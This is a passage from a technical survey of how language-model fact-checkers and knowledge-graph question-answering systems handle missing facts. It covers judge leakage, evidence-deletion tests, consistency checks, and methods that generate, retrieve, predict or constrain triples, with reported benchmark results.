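Alternatively, a prompt can require the judge to cite evidence for each step of its reasoning. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) does this, and tells the judge to accept a complete path of evidence but not related premises alone. For the coach answer, the judge would find no triple to cite for the step from the Ravens to Harbaugh.

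Judges that accept chains of triples as support can also accept weak chains. Osmanaj's thesis treats the claim that T3 induces fatty acid metabolism as supported by three triples: T3 activates a receptor, the receptor regulates a protein called ChREBP, and ChREBP induces fatty acid metabolism. But "regulates" could mean that the receptor suppresses ChREBP, so the triples don't entail the claim. The thesis's reference text does state that the receptor increases ChREBP, and a careful judge would have to cite that triple instead of the "regulates" one.

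### Judges that already know the answer

A judge model can mark a claim as supported even though the retrieved evidence does not state it, because the claim matches what the model learned in training. This error, called judge leakage, is gap-filling by the checker. In 2024, for example, a judge that had learned who coached the Ravens might have labelled the coaching claim supported after reading only the ownership triples.

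Language models readily judge claims without evidence. When Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, asked Llama 3.1 to check claims directly, it replied that there was not enough evidence for nearly half of them and judged the rest from parametric knowledge. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), a small model averaged 72.2 out of 100 across nine datasets at separating true claims from false ones without retrieved text, and 78.2 with it. A model checking claims can therefore score well on some tests while making little use of the evidence.

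*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this by deleting evidence. A judge labels a claim and cites the sentences behind its verdict. The experimenters delete those sentences and ask again, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds. Once no supporting evidence remains, the right label is "not enough information".

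After the experimenters removed the sentence stating that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, Llama 3 8B still labelled that claim supported and cited an unrelated sentence. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER, the share of claims that kept their original verdict fell at first and then levelled off above zero.

Their score for the judge's reaction to the first deletion is 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀, where *a*₀ is the judge's accuracy with all the evidence and *a*₁ is its accuracy after the deletion, both measured against the original labels. If 80% of verdicts match the labels before the deletion and 50% match afterwards, the score is 1 − 0.5/0.8, or about 0.38. A judge that always withdrew its verdict would score 1. A low score may mean that the judge relied on memory, or that it cited the wrong sentence and left the right one in place. Further rounds of deletion make the second explanation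 less likely.

Deng and colleagues also trained judges on pairs of examples. One example in each pair had all its evidence and the correct label, and the other had the evidence removed and the label "not enough information". These judges relied more on the evidence than judges with standard training and were no less accurate.

Ordinary tests can miss leakage. The errors planted in the Vienna thesis were mostly inventions, which a judge might reject because they are unfamiliar or false, while true claims missing from the evidence are harder to catch. LLM-AggreFact labels such claims as unsupported but doesn't record which unsupported claims are true, so a checker's score doesn't measure how many it passed because they were true. A developer could test a judge for leakage directly by giving it well-known facts alongside evidence that omits them.

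### Agreement among repeated answers

Some checkers use no evidence at all. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, ask a model the same question several times, on the theory that it will repeat facts it knows and vary those it invents. The system extracts triples from the first answer and looks for each of them in the repeated answers. In its simplest version, the hallucination score of a fact *f* is

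*H*(*f*) = 1 − (repeated answers that contain *f*) / (all repeated answers).

Another version asks a language model whether each repeated answer supports the fact, so the answer can use different wording. On 5,488 facts from generated biographies, its area under the precision-recall curve was 93.4, compared with 65.8 for random scores and 86.2 for SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that scores whole sentences. GPT-4o had labelled the facts by comparing them with Wikipedia, so the test measured how well agreement among the repeated answers predicts truth.

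Identifying individual suspect facts also helped with corrections. When GPT-4o rewrote the biographies without a list of suspected errors, 23% of the sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%. Most sentences remained wrong because GPT-4o still had to recall the correct facts.

Agreement among repeated answers is very little evidence that the retrieved facts support a claim. If a model names Harbaugh in all ten answers, the coaching claim gets a hallucination score of 0, and so does the ownership claim. The checker therefore can't distinguish the retrieved ownership link from the remembered coaching link, even after the Ravens have changed coaches. If six answers name Harbaugh and four name Minter, Harbaugh's score rises to 0.4, but the retrieved evidence still doesn't identify the coach. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose,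 in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, make the same criticism of consistency checks in general, which fail when a model is confident in something false or unsure of something true.

### Which checks test support and which test truth

Whether a check tests support or truth depends on what it compares the answer with.

| Method | Compares the answer with | What it tests |
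|---|---|---|
| Vienna thesis (Osmanaj) | triples from the reference text | support |
| GraphCheck (Chen and colleagues) | the source document | support |
| KEA Explain (Haskins and Adams), with context | a graph of the supplied text | support |
| KEA Explain, with Wikidata | Wikidata and entity descriptions | truth, where these cover it |
| FactSelfCheck (Sawczyn and colleagues) | other answers from the same model | agreement, as a sign of truth |

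A judge that leaks turns a support test into a partial truth test, usually without anyone noticing.

A truth test against a graph can go wrong when the graph lacks the relevant fact. Using Wikidata, KEA Explain flagged 98.4% of the false sentences in a set of generated biographies, but only 73.4% of the sentences it flagged were false. Haskins and Adams attribute many of the false alarms to obscure entities missing from Wikidata. Under the open-world assumption, many of these claims should have been labelled "not stated", but KEA Explain has only two labels. Its results give an F1 of 0.841. Flagging every sentence would give 0.844, because 73% of the sentences were false.

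Its explanations also depend on finding a conflict. The system looks for pairs of triples that agree in two places and differ in the third, such as one that gives Paris as the capital of France and another that gives Rome. No ownership triple conflicts with Harbaugh in this way, so the system would have no pair to explain the missing link with. In a trial of 20 explanations, the average rating fell from 4.85 out of 5 for the least accurate summaries to 3.15 for those with the mildest errors. Haskins and Adams suspect that mild errors produce fewer conflicting triples.

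### Deleting the cited triple

A model may answer from memory even when the retrieved evidence supports its answer. The removal test checks whether the answer depends on that evidence by deleting the triple the model cited, asking the question again, and comparing the two answers.

| Result after deletion | What it shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model abstains | it needed the triple to answer | whether the triple supports the whole answer |
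| The answer stays the same | the model can reach it without the triple | whether it used memory or other evidence |
| The answer changes | the triple may have mattered | whether the answer would have changed anyway |

If a model abstains when its cited triples are removed, that doesn't prove the triples supported its answer. In the coach question, suppose the model names Harbaugh and cites the ownership triples. Without them, it may be unable to identify the team and so abstain. The answer depended on those triples even though they never supported the coaching claim. The removal test therefore has to follow the labelling step and can't replace it.

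An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. If the model still names Minter after the coach triple is removed, another triple may contain the same fact in reverse. The model may also have used the coach triple the first time and relied on memory only when that triple was missing.

*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) applied the test to a knowledge graph, using 25 multi-hop questions that the model, Mistral Small 4, had failed to answer correctly without retrieval. For each question, the researchers deleted every entity the system had cited, which is a larger change than deleting one triple. As a control, they made random deletions of the same size that left the cited entities in place. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 25.

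| System | Nothing deleted | Cited entities deleted | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model searches freely | 19 | 9 | 21 |
| Model must submit evidence before answering | 20 | 8 | 19 |
| Model may cite only entities it visited | 18 | 10 | 20 |
| Fixed search | 15 | 7 | 14.7 |

Deleting the cited entities changed 68% to 80% of the answers, compared with 31% to 53% for random deletion, so the citations generally pointed to evidence that the systems needed. Because random deletion also changed many answers, a change in one answer is weak evidence that the system relied on the cited entities. A developer should repeat the question and include a control.

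Each system still answered 7 to 10 questions correctly after the entities it had cited were removed. Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that citations don't fully account for the answers. Other routes through the graph or lucky guesses on questions that compare two things could explain some of these correct answers.

They also tried the reverse, deleting everything except the cited entities. The free search then answered 17 questions correctly, but the two restricted versions answered only 7 and 6. Restoring the rest of the graph while hiding the text attached to uncited entities raised their scores to 15 and 16. The systems seem to have needed the uncited entities partly to reach the evidence, so the cited entities can be enough to support an answer but not enough for the system to find it again.

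A loss of evidence may not affect scores that measure only the answer. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) cites work by Ahmad and Khan in which removing graph retrieval left word-overlap accuracy intact but eliminated all traceable evidence.

In KG-RAG, what a deletion test measures also depends on where the triple is deleted. If a developer deletes it from the graph, the system searches again and may find another route, so the result reflects both the search and the model. Deleting the triple from the prompt while leaving the others unchanged tests only the model's use of that evidence.

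## Audits of systems that add missing facts to the graph

A system can also fill gaps openly by writing the missing triple as a separate step before it answers. An added triple is easier to audit than a remembered fact inside a sentence, because someone can compare it with the original or ask where it came from. These systems differ mainly in whether they get the triple from the model's memory, a text, patterns in the graph, or the web.

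### Asking the model for the missing triple

Generate-on-Graph, the system that Xu and colleagues tested on damaged graphs, can write new triples when its search finds no direct answer. Their main example asks for the time zone of the area where Apple has its headquarters. The search finds that the headquarters are in Cupertino, but the triple giving Cupertino's time zone is missing. The system then takes three steps:

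1. **Choose.** A keyword-ranking method picks the most relevant triples already retrieved, here that Cupertino is in California and adjoins Palo Alto.
2. **Generate.** The model reads these triples and writes new ones, either by reasoning from them or from memory. It repeats this several times to reduce errors.
3. **Verify.** The model reads the candidates and keeps those that seem most likely to be accurate, here (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time).

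The system then adds this triple to the prompt as an "Observation", the label it also uses for search results.

The verification prompt tells the model to select triples "based on your inherent knowledge". The model therefore checks the triples against the same memory that produced them, which may catch a slip but will usually pass a fact that the model learned wrongly. The check also gives no provenance, because no passage or stored triple backs the result. In the Cupertino case, one could infer the time zone from the city being in California and California keeping Pacific time, but the second premise also comes from memory, and the system doesn't record the inference.

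Xu and colleagues report one failure on a question about the mascot of Syracuse University's athletics programme. The model generated "Orangemen", a name for the team, although the mascot is Otto the Orange. In another case, the model's answer was right but its reasoning was circular. The question was which Central American nation has the Alta Verapaz Department, but the graph placed Guatemala only in North America. The model called the generation step with the words "Central America includes Guatemala", received a triple that repeated them, and wrote that the new triples "confirm" the answer.

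With GPT-3.5 on ComplexWebQuestions, the system generated triples for 36% of questions after 40% deletion, and for 21% even on the full graph. In one full-graph case, it missed the relation linking Montreal to its province and generated a triple naming Quebec. Removing the generation step lowered accuracy on the damaged graph only slightly, from 50.6% to 48.6%. Xu and colleagues attribute the small drop to the system searching the graph more thoroughly without this step.

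A system can keep generated values separate from retrieved ones. *GenSPARQL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends SPARQL, the standard query language for knowledge graphs, so that a query can use a language model to generate values the graph lacks. The query's writer names the variable that the model will fill, so the generated values remain identifiable, and the system doesn't store them in the graph. Three open models were right for 55% to 59% of the football players for whom they gave a position. Answering "midfielder" for everyone would have been right for 33%. For the birth years of Nobel laureates, the models were right 69% to 90% of the time.

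### Comparing generated and retrieved triples

The June 2026 study *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* compares Generate-on-Graph with its own system, TGComplete, which takes missing triples from text. The study uses the same deletion method as Xu and colleagues, at rates of 20% and 40%, on ComplexWebQuestions and WebQuestionsSP, giving four subsets of 300 questions each. The experimenters know which triples they deleted, so they can check each added triple against the originals.

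The comparison covered seven systems, all using Qwen2.5-7B: Generate-on-Graph, TGComplete, Think-on-Graph, the model alone, and three systems that retrieve text (Vector RAG, Self-RAG and HippoRAG) from the Wikipedia articles of 6,040 entities. On ComplexWebQuestions with 40% deletion, Generate-on-Graph answered 39.3% of questions correctly and TGComplete 38.3%, while none of the others exceeded 13%.

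When TGComplete needs a missing link, it proceeds as follows:

1. It retrieves five passages about the head entity and the relation, and the model extracts a candidate for the tail.
2. It rejects the candidate if the graph already has a different value for a relation that allows only one, such as place of birth.
3. Otherwise it computes the score 0.35*a* + 0.65*e*. Here *a* rises from 0 to 1 with the number of articles that mention both entities together, and *e* is 1 if the model judges that the passages entail the triple, 0.6 if it is uncertain and 0 if they do not.
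4. It adds the triple if the score is at least 0.5. If not, it searches again up to twice and then leaves the gap.

An "entailed" verdict contributes 0.65, which is always enough for the triple to pass. An "uncertain" verdict contributes 0.39, so the triple still passes if *a* is at least about 0.31. For the coach question, a doubtful triple could therefore pass because several articles mention Harbaugh and the Ravens together. The prompt also doesn't stop the model from using its own knowledge when judging, so judge leakage is possible.

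The study calls triples edges and uses four measures of their quality:

- **Edge precision** is the share of added triples that match a deleted triple exactly.
- **Edge recall** is the share of deleted triples that the system restored.
- **Strict faithfulness** is the share of added triples that a source passage strictly entails, as judged by a different model from the one that wrote them.
- **The no-passage rate** is the share of added triples with no supporting passage.

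The table gives the results at 40% deletion, with Generate-on-Graph's generated triples first and TGComplete's retrieved triples second.

| Measure | ComplexWebQuestions: generated / retrieved | WebQuestionsSP: generated / retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Triples added | 507 / 158 | 370 / 257 |
| Questions answered correctly | 39.3% / 38.3% | 64.0% / 68.3% |
| Edge precision | 2.6% / 15.2% | 13.5% / 21.4% |
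| Edge recall | 8.8% / 6.5% | 5.9% / 4.7% |
| Strict faithfulness | 2.3% / 16.8% | 3.5% / 11.7% |
| No-passage rate | 89.7% / 34.8% | 84.0% / 46.7% |

Retrieved triples clearly had better provenance, and no subset showed a statistically significant difference in answer accuracy. But TGComplete's provenance was still poor. On ComplexWebQuestions, about 65% of its triples had a passage, but passages strictly entailed only 17% of its triples, so many of those passages gave weak support at best.

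The precision figures probably understate how many generated triples were true, because an exact match requires the same relation name and Generate-on-Graph generates its own relation names. In the Montreal case, it used "located_in" where Freebase has a relation for a place's state, so exact matching would have marked a true triple as wrong.

The recall figures are also hard to reconcile with the precision figures. On ComplexWebQuestions, the precision figures imply about 13 matching triples (2.6% of 507) and about 24 (15.2% of 158), yet TGComplete has the lower recall. The two measures may use different matching rules or treat repeated triples differently.

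### True triples that no passage states

The study's main finding was that 76% to 96% of the correct added triples, depending on the system and subset, had no passage that entailed them. A triple counted as correct if it matched a deleted triple or one still in the graph. The experimenters looked for every article that mentioned both the head and the tail, and a separate model judged whether the text stated the relation. For (English, spoken in, Cyprus), the two names appeared together only because of a mention of "James II of Cyprus".

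Knowledge graphs hold many facts that prose leaves out or spreads over several sentences. A city's time zone, for example, usually appears in the table beside its Wikipedia article rather than in the text. The search didn't cover such tables or the wider web, and it didn't combine passages. "Unverifiable" therefore means no single article in this collection states the fact, and a broader search could easily confirm that people speak English in Cyprus.

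Textual support didn't separate true triples from false ones either. Among the triples that Generate-on-Graph added on ComplexWebQuestions, about 4% of both the correct and the incorrect ones had support. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* still treats support as a weak sign of truth, because TGComplete's precision was higher. But TGComplete also drew its candidates from text, which could explain the higher precision even if checking for support didn't help. Of the triples that TGComplete rejected, 24% on ComplexWebQuestions and 50% on WebQuestionsSP were correct.

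A control experiment applied TGComplete's check to the triples generated by Generate-on-Graph. On ComplexWebQuestions, the check rejected 453 of the 507 triples, and the share of correct answers fell only from 39.3% to 38.7%. Of the 54 triples that remained, 83% still had no source passage. Filtering can't supply a source for a triple that the model produced from memory, so a system that needs provenance has to draw its triples from text.

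Rejecting so many triples cost little because few answers depended on them. The experimenters traced Generate-on-Graph's 118 correct answers on ComplexWebQuestions at 40% deletion:

| How the answer could be reached | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| through real triples alone | 66.1% |
| only with an added triple that lacked support | 3.4% |
| not through any triple, real or added | 30.5% |

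The study combines the first and last rows to conclude that 96.6% of correct answers did not depend on an unsupported added triple. But the last row includes about 36 answers that the model supplied directly, most likely from memory. Generate-on-Graph has a step for filling gaps openly, yet the model filled many more of them without using it. The first row may also include answers from memory, since a model can ignore a path that leads to its answer.

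Better triples didn't make the final answers easier to check. Two annotators examined 120 answers without knowing which system had produced them. They could verify 6.7% of TGComplete's answers and 5.0% of Generate-on-Graph's, a difference too small to favour either system.

### Predicting links from the rest of the graph

Explore-over-Graph, which El Khatib and Difallah introduced in September 2026, proposes missing links from patterns in the graph. It splits the question into sub-questions and works hop by hop:

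1. It lists the relations attached to the current entity and adds those that are common for entities of the same type. A relation's score is its share of all the relations recorded for that type.
2. The language model keeps the relations that suit the question.
3. A link-prediction model, ComplEx, ranks the entities that could be at the other end of each relation.
4. The language model chooses among the top-ranked entities and judges whether it can answer or needs another hop.

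ComplEx learns a list of complex numbers for each entity and relation from the triples in the graph. It scores a triple (*h*, *r*, *t*) by the real part of the sum of *hᵢ* × *rᵢ* × *t̄ᵢ*, where the bar marks the complex conjugate. The conjugate lets "A is the parent of B" score differently from "B is the parent of A".

Football teams usually have a head coach, so the first step could propose that relation for the Ravens even if their coach triple were missing. Ranking the right coach first is harder. Li and Song's impossibility result implies that if the rest of the graph didn't change when Minter replaced Harbaugh, ComplEx would rank the two in the same order before and after.

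The table shows the percentage of questions that Explore-over-Graph answered correctly with the full graph and after 40% deletion, and the percentage that each model answered correctly without a graph.

| Model | WebQuestionsSP: full / 40% deletion / no graph | ComplexWebQuestions: full / 40% deletion / no graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83.7 / 77.6 / 76.0 | 64.4 / 55.7 / 54.1 |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 / 83.5 / 76.4 | 72.0 / 64.7 / 55.5 |
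| GPT-5.5 | 87.3 / 83.8 / 79.1 | 80.5 / 75.9 / 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 / 85.4 / 80.7 | 77.6 / 68.8 / 62.8 |

With the two newest models and 40% deletion, Explore-over-Graph beat Think-on-Graph by 5.2 and 6.8 points on WebQuestionsSP. On ComplexWebQuestions, it led by only 1.8 points with GPT-5.5 and 0.6 with Opus 4.8. Its lead was clearest on BRINK's incomplete Wikidata graph, where its F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.40 for the next best system without task training. BRINK deletes only facts that follow a pattern in the graph, which suits link prediction.

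The error analysis divides wrong answers by whether the chains the system retrieved contained the correct answer. After 40% deletion, the correct answer was missing from the chains in about 90% of errors on both question sets. El Khatib and Difallah conclude that better link prediction would help more than a better language model. The analysis covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't count correct answers that rest on a false link.

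Link prediction also became much less precise as the graph lost triples. In a separate test, the right entity's average rank was 2 on the full graph, 15 after 40% deletion and 51 after 80%, so the language model had to find the right name further down the list. After 40% deletion, using ComplEx's top-ranked candidate instead of letting the language model choose lowered accuracy on WebQuestionsSP from 77.6% to 69.8%. The language model sees the candidates' names, so it may recognise an answer it remembers. Renaming the entities would show how much of the gain comes from memory.

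### Whether a predicted link counts as evidence

A predicted link doesn't count as support in the strict sense, because the graph neither states nor entails it. It resembles the inference that Einstein was German because he was born in Ulm. Anyone with the same graph and the same trained model can reproduce the link's score, which is an advantage over a remembered fact. But the score comes from numbers fitted to the whole graph, so no particular triple or passage backs the link. A system can reasonably use such a link to decide where to search next, or show it to the user marked as a prediction.

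Calibration makes predictions more useful, but they still aren't evidence. *ConRAD* (2026) lets a user set a target for recall, the share of all correct answers that the system returns, and skips prediction when the graph already has enough evidence. Even with 40% of the graph missing, recall fell at most 0.0464 below the target. But a system can reach a recall target by returning more wrong answers along with the correct ones, so users can't tell from the guarantee whether any particular link is true.

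### Allowing only triples from the graph

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding on Graphs*, took the opposite approach. Their system makes the model write a well-formed chain, which has to meet two conditions:

- every triple in the chain is in the graph;
- every triple contains an entity that appears in the question or in an earlier triple.

A program enforces both conditions as the model writes. For a question about the film *Blue Hawaii*, once the model has written the title, the program permits only relations that the graph records for that film, such as its actors or filming locations, by giving every other token a probability of zero. When the triple is complete, the program lifts the restriction, and the model can write ordinary text until it starts the next triple.

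Without the restriction, 11% to 20% of the triples that three small models wrote from the same prompt broke one of the conditions, while none did with the restriction. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions rose from 72.1% to 75.6%.

These tests included only questions whose answers were in the graph. Li and colleagues had removed the others after finding that models fell back on their internal knowledge when the graph had no plausible answer. The restriction can't prevent models from doing this because it applies only to triples. In the coach question, a model could write the ownership triple correctly and then name Harbaugh in the ordinary text after it. A reader would see a valid chain followed by an answer that the chain doesn't support.

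A stricter rule could accept an answer only when a complete chain of triples leads to it, but it would reject a correct answer if one triple were missing. In Li and Song's Lou Seal question, for example, it would reject 2014 if the graph lacked the triple linking the Giants to that year.

Restricting the triples also seems to improve traceability more than accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe a test of Graph Constrained Reasoning, a related method, on ComplexWebQuestions. Removing the restriction hardly changed the number of correct answers, but far fewer of those answers had paths that matched the graph.

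A milder policy removes candidates that violate a condition and keeps those that merely lack support. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) tested this policy on Hetionet, a biomedical graph. Precision rose from 0.41 to 0.66 and recall did not fall. Most of the gain came from a query with a negated condition. In a second test with 10% of the relevant triples removed, recall again did not fall, but the missing triples lowered precision because a system can't exclude a candidate without the triple that would disqualify it.

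### Searching outside the graph

*Plan Then Retrieve* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Graph-RFT, which trains a model to search the web when the graph lacks a fact. The model first writes a plan that divides the question into steps. It then searches the graph for each step. If it finds nothing or judges the result insufficient, it sends the entity and relation to a search engine and reads the top results.

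In one example, the question is "Which team with a mascot named Rocky does Nate Robinson play for?" The graph links Rocky to the Denver Nuggets but has no team for Robinson. The web result lists the Nuggets among the teams he has played for, and the model answers "Denver Nuggets". But the same passage gives his current team as Homenetmen Beirut, so the answer treats a past team as a present one. A reader can spot the error by checking the model's source, which would not be possible if the model had recalled the team from memory.

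Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B first on 4,862 worked examples and then with rewards for correct answers and useful searches. They also describe a penalty of 0.1 for searching the web when the graph is complete, or for failing to find the answer on the web when the graph is incomplete. Under the formula as printed, though, the penalty would affect only badly formatted answers, because any answer in the right format earns at least 0.1 instead. Applying the penalty also requires knowing whether the graph is complete. The experimenters knew because they had deleted the triples themselves, but the owner of a real graph usually doesn't.

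After 40% deletion, Graph-RFT answered 67.2% of ComplexWebQuestions and 86.3% of WebQuestionsSP correctly. Without web search, it scored 62.6% and 83.4%. Planning helped more than web search on both sets, since removing it lowered the scores to 55.3% and 74.2%.

Graph-RFT can still fill gaps from memory. The model uses its own knowledge if it reaches its search limit without an answer, and the message it receives after an empty graph search also allows this. The reward is based on comparing the answer with an answer key, so a correct answer from memory can receive as much reward as one from a web page.

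### Accuracy, provenance and cost

No study has tested all five systems under the same conditions. The accuracy figures below are for ComplexWebQuestions after 40% deletion. They vary partly because the systems use different models and training.

| System | Accuracy | Source of an added link | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-on-Graph | 60.4% (GPT-4) | the model's memory | repeated calls to the model |
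| TGComplete | 38.3% (Qwen2.5-7B) | a text passage | 1.6 times Generate-on-Graph's time per question |
| Explore-over-Graph | 64.7% (GPT-4) | patterns in the graph | about 5 hours to train ComplEx on Freebase, then about 12 seconds per question |
| Decoding on Graphs | not tested | adds no triples | access to the model's weights and slower writing |
| Graph-RFT | 67.2% (trained Qwen2.5-7B) | a web page | training on eight GPUs, and web searches |

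Generate-on-Graph is most useful for familiar facts that texts rarely state, such as a city's time zone. A strict check against passages would reject many such facts even when they are true. TGComplete is a better choice when someone has to audit the added triples, as long as they also check whether each cited passage states the fact.

Explore-over-Graph suits graphs with regular patterns. It might be especially useful for a company's private graph, which a language model is unlikely to have seen in training, though El Khatib and Difallah tested it only on public graphs. Decoding on Graphs works best when someone vouches that the graph is complete.

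Searching outside the graph is most justified for recent changes, which neither an older model nor an older graph contains. The search still has to reach a current source. On 200 questions that needed recent knowledge, TGComplete answered only 14.5% correctly and Generate-on-Graph 13.5%.

The risk from a wrong addition grows if a system stores it. Song and colleagues suggest adding to the graph any missing triples found through web search, which would save later searches. If a developer stored a generated triple naming Harbaugh as the Ravens' coach without marking its origin, the next graph search would retrieve it like any other triple. A claim checker would then label an answer based on it "supported", with no sign that the triple was a guess.
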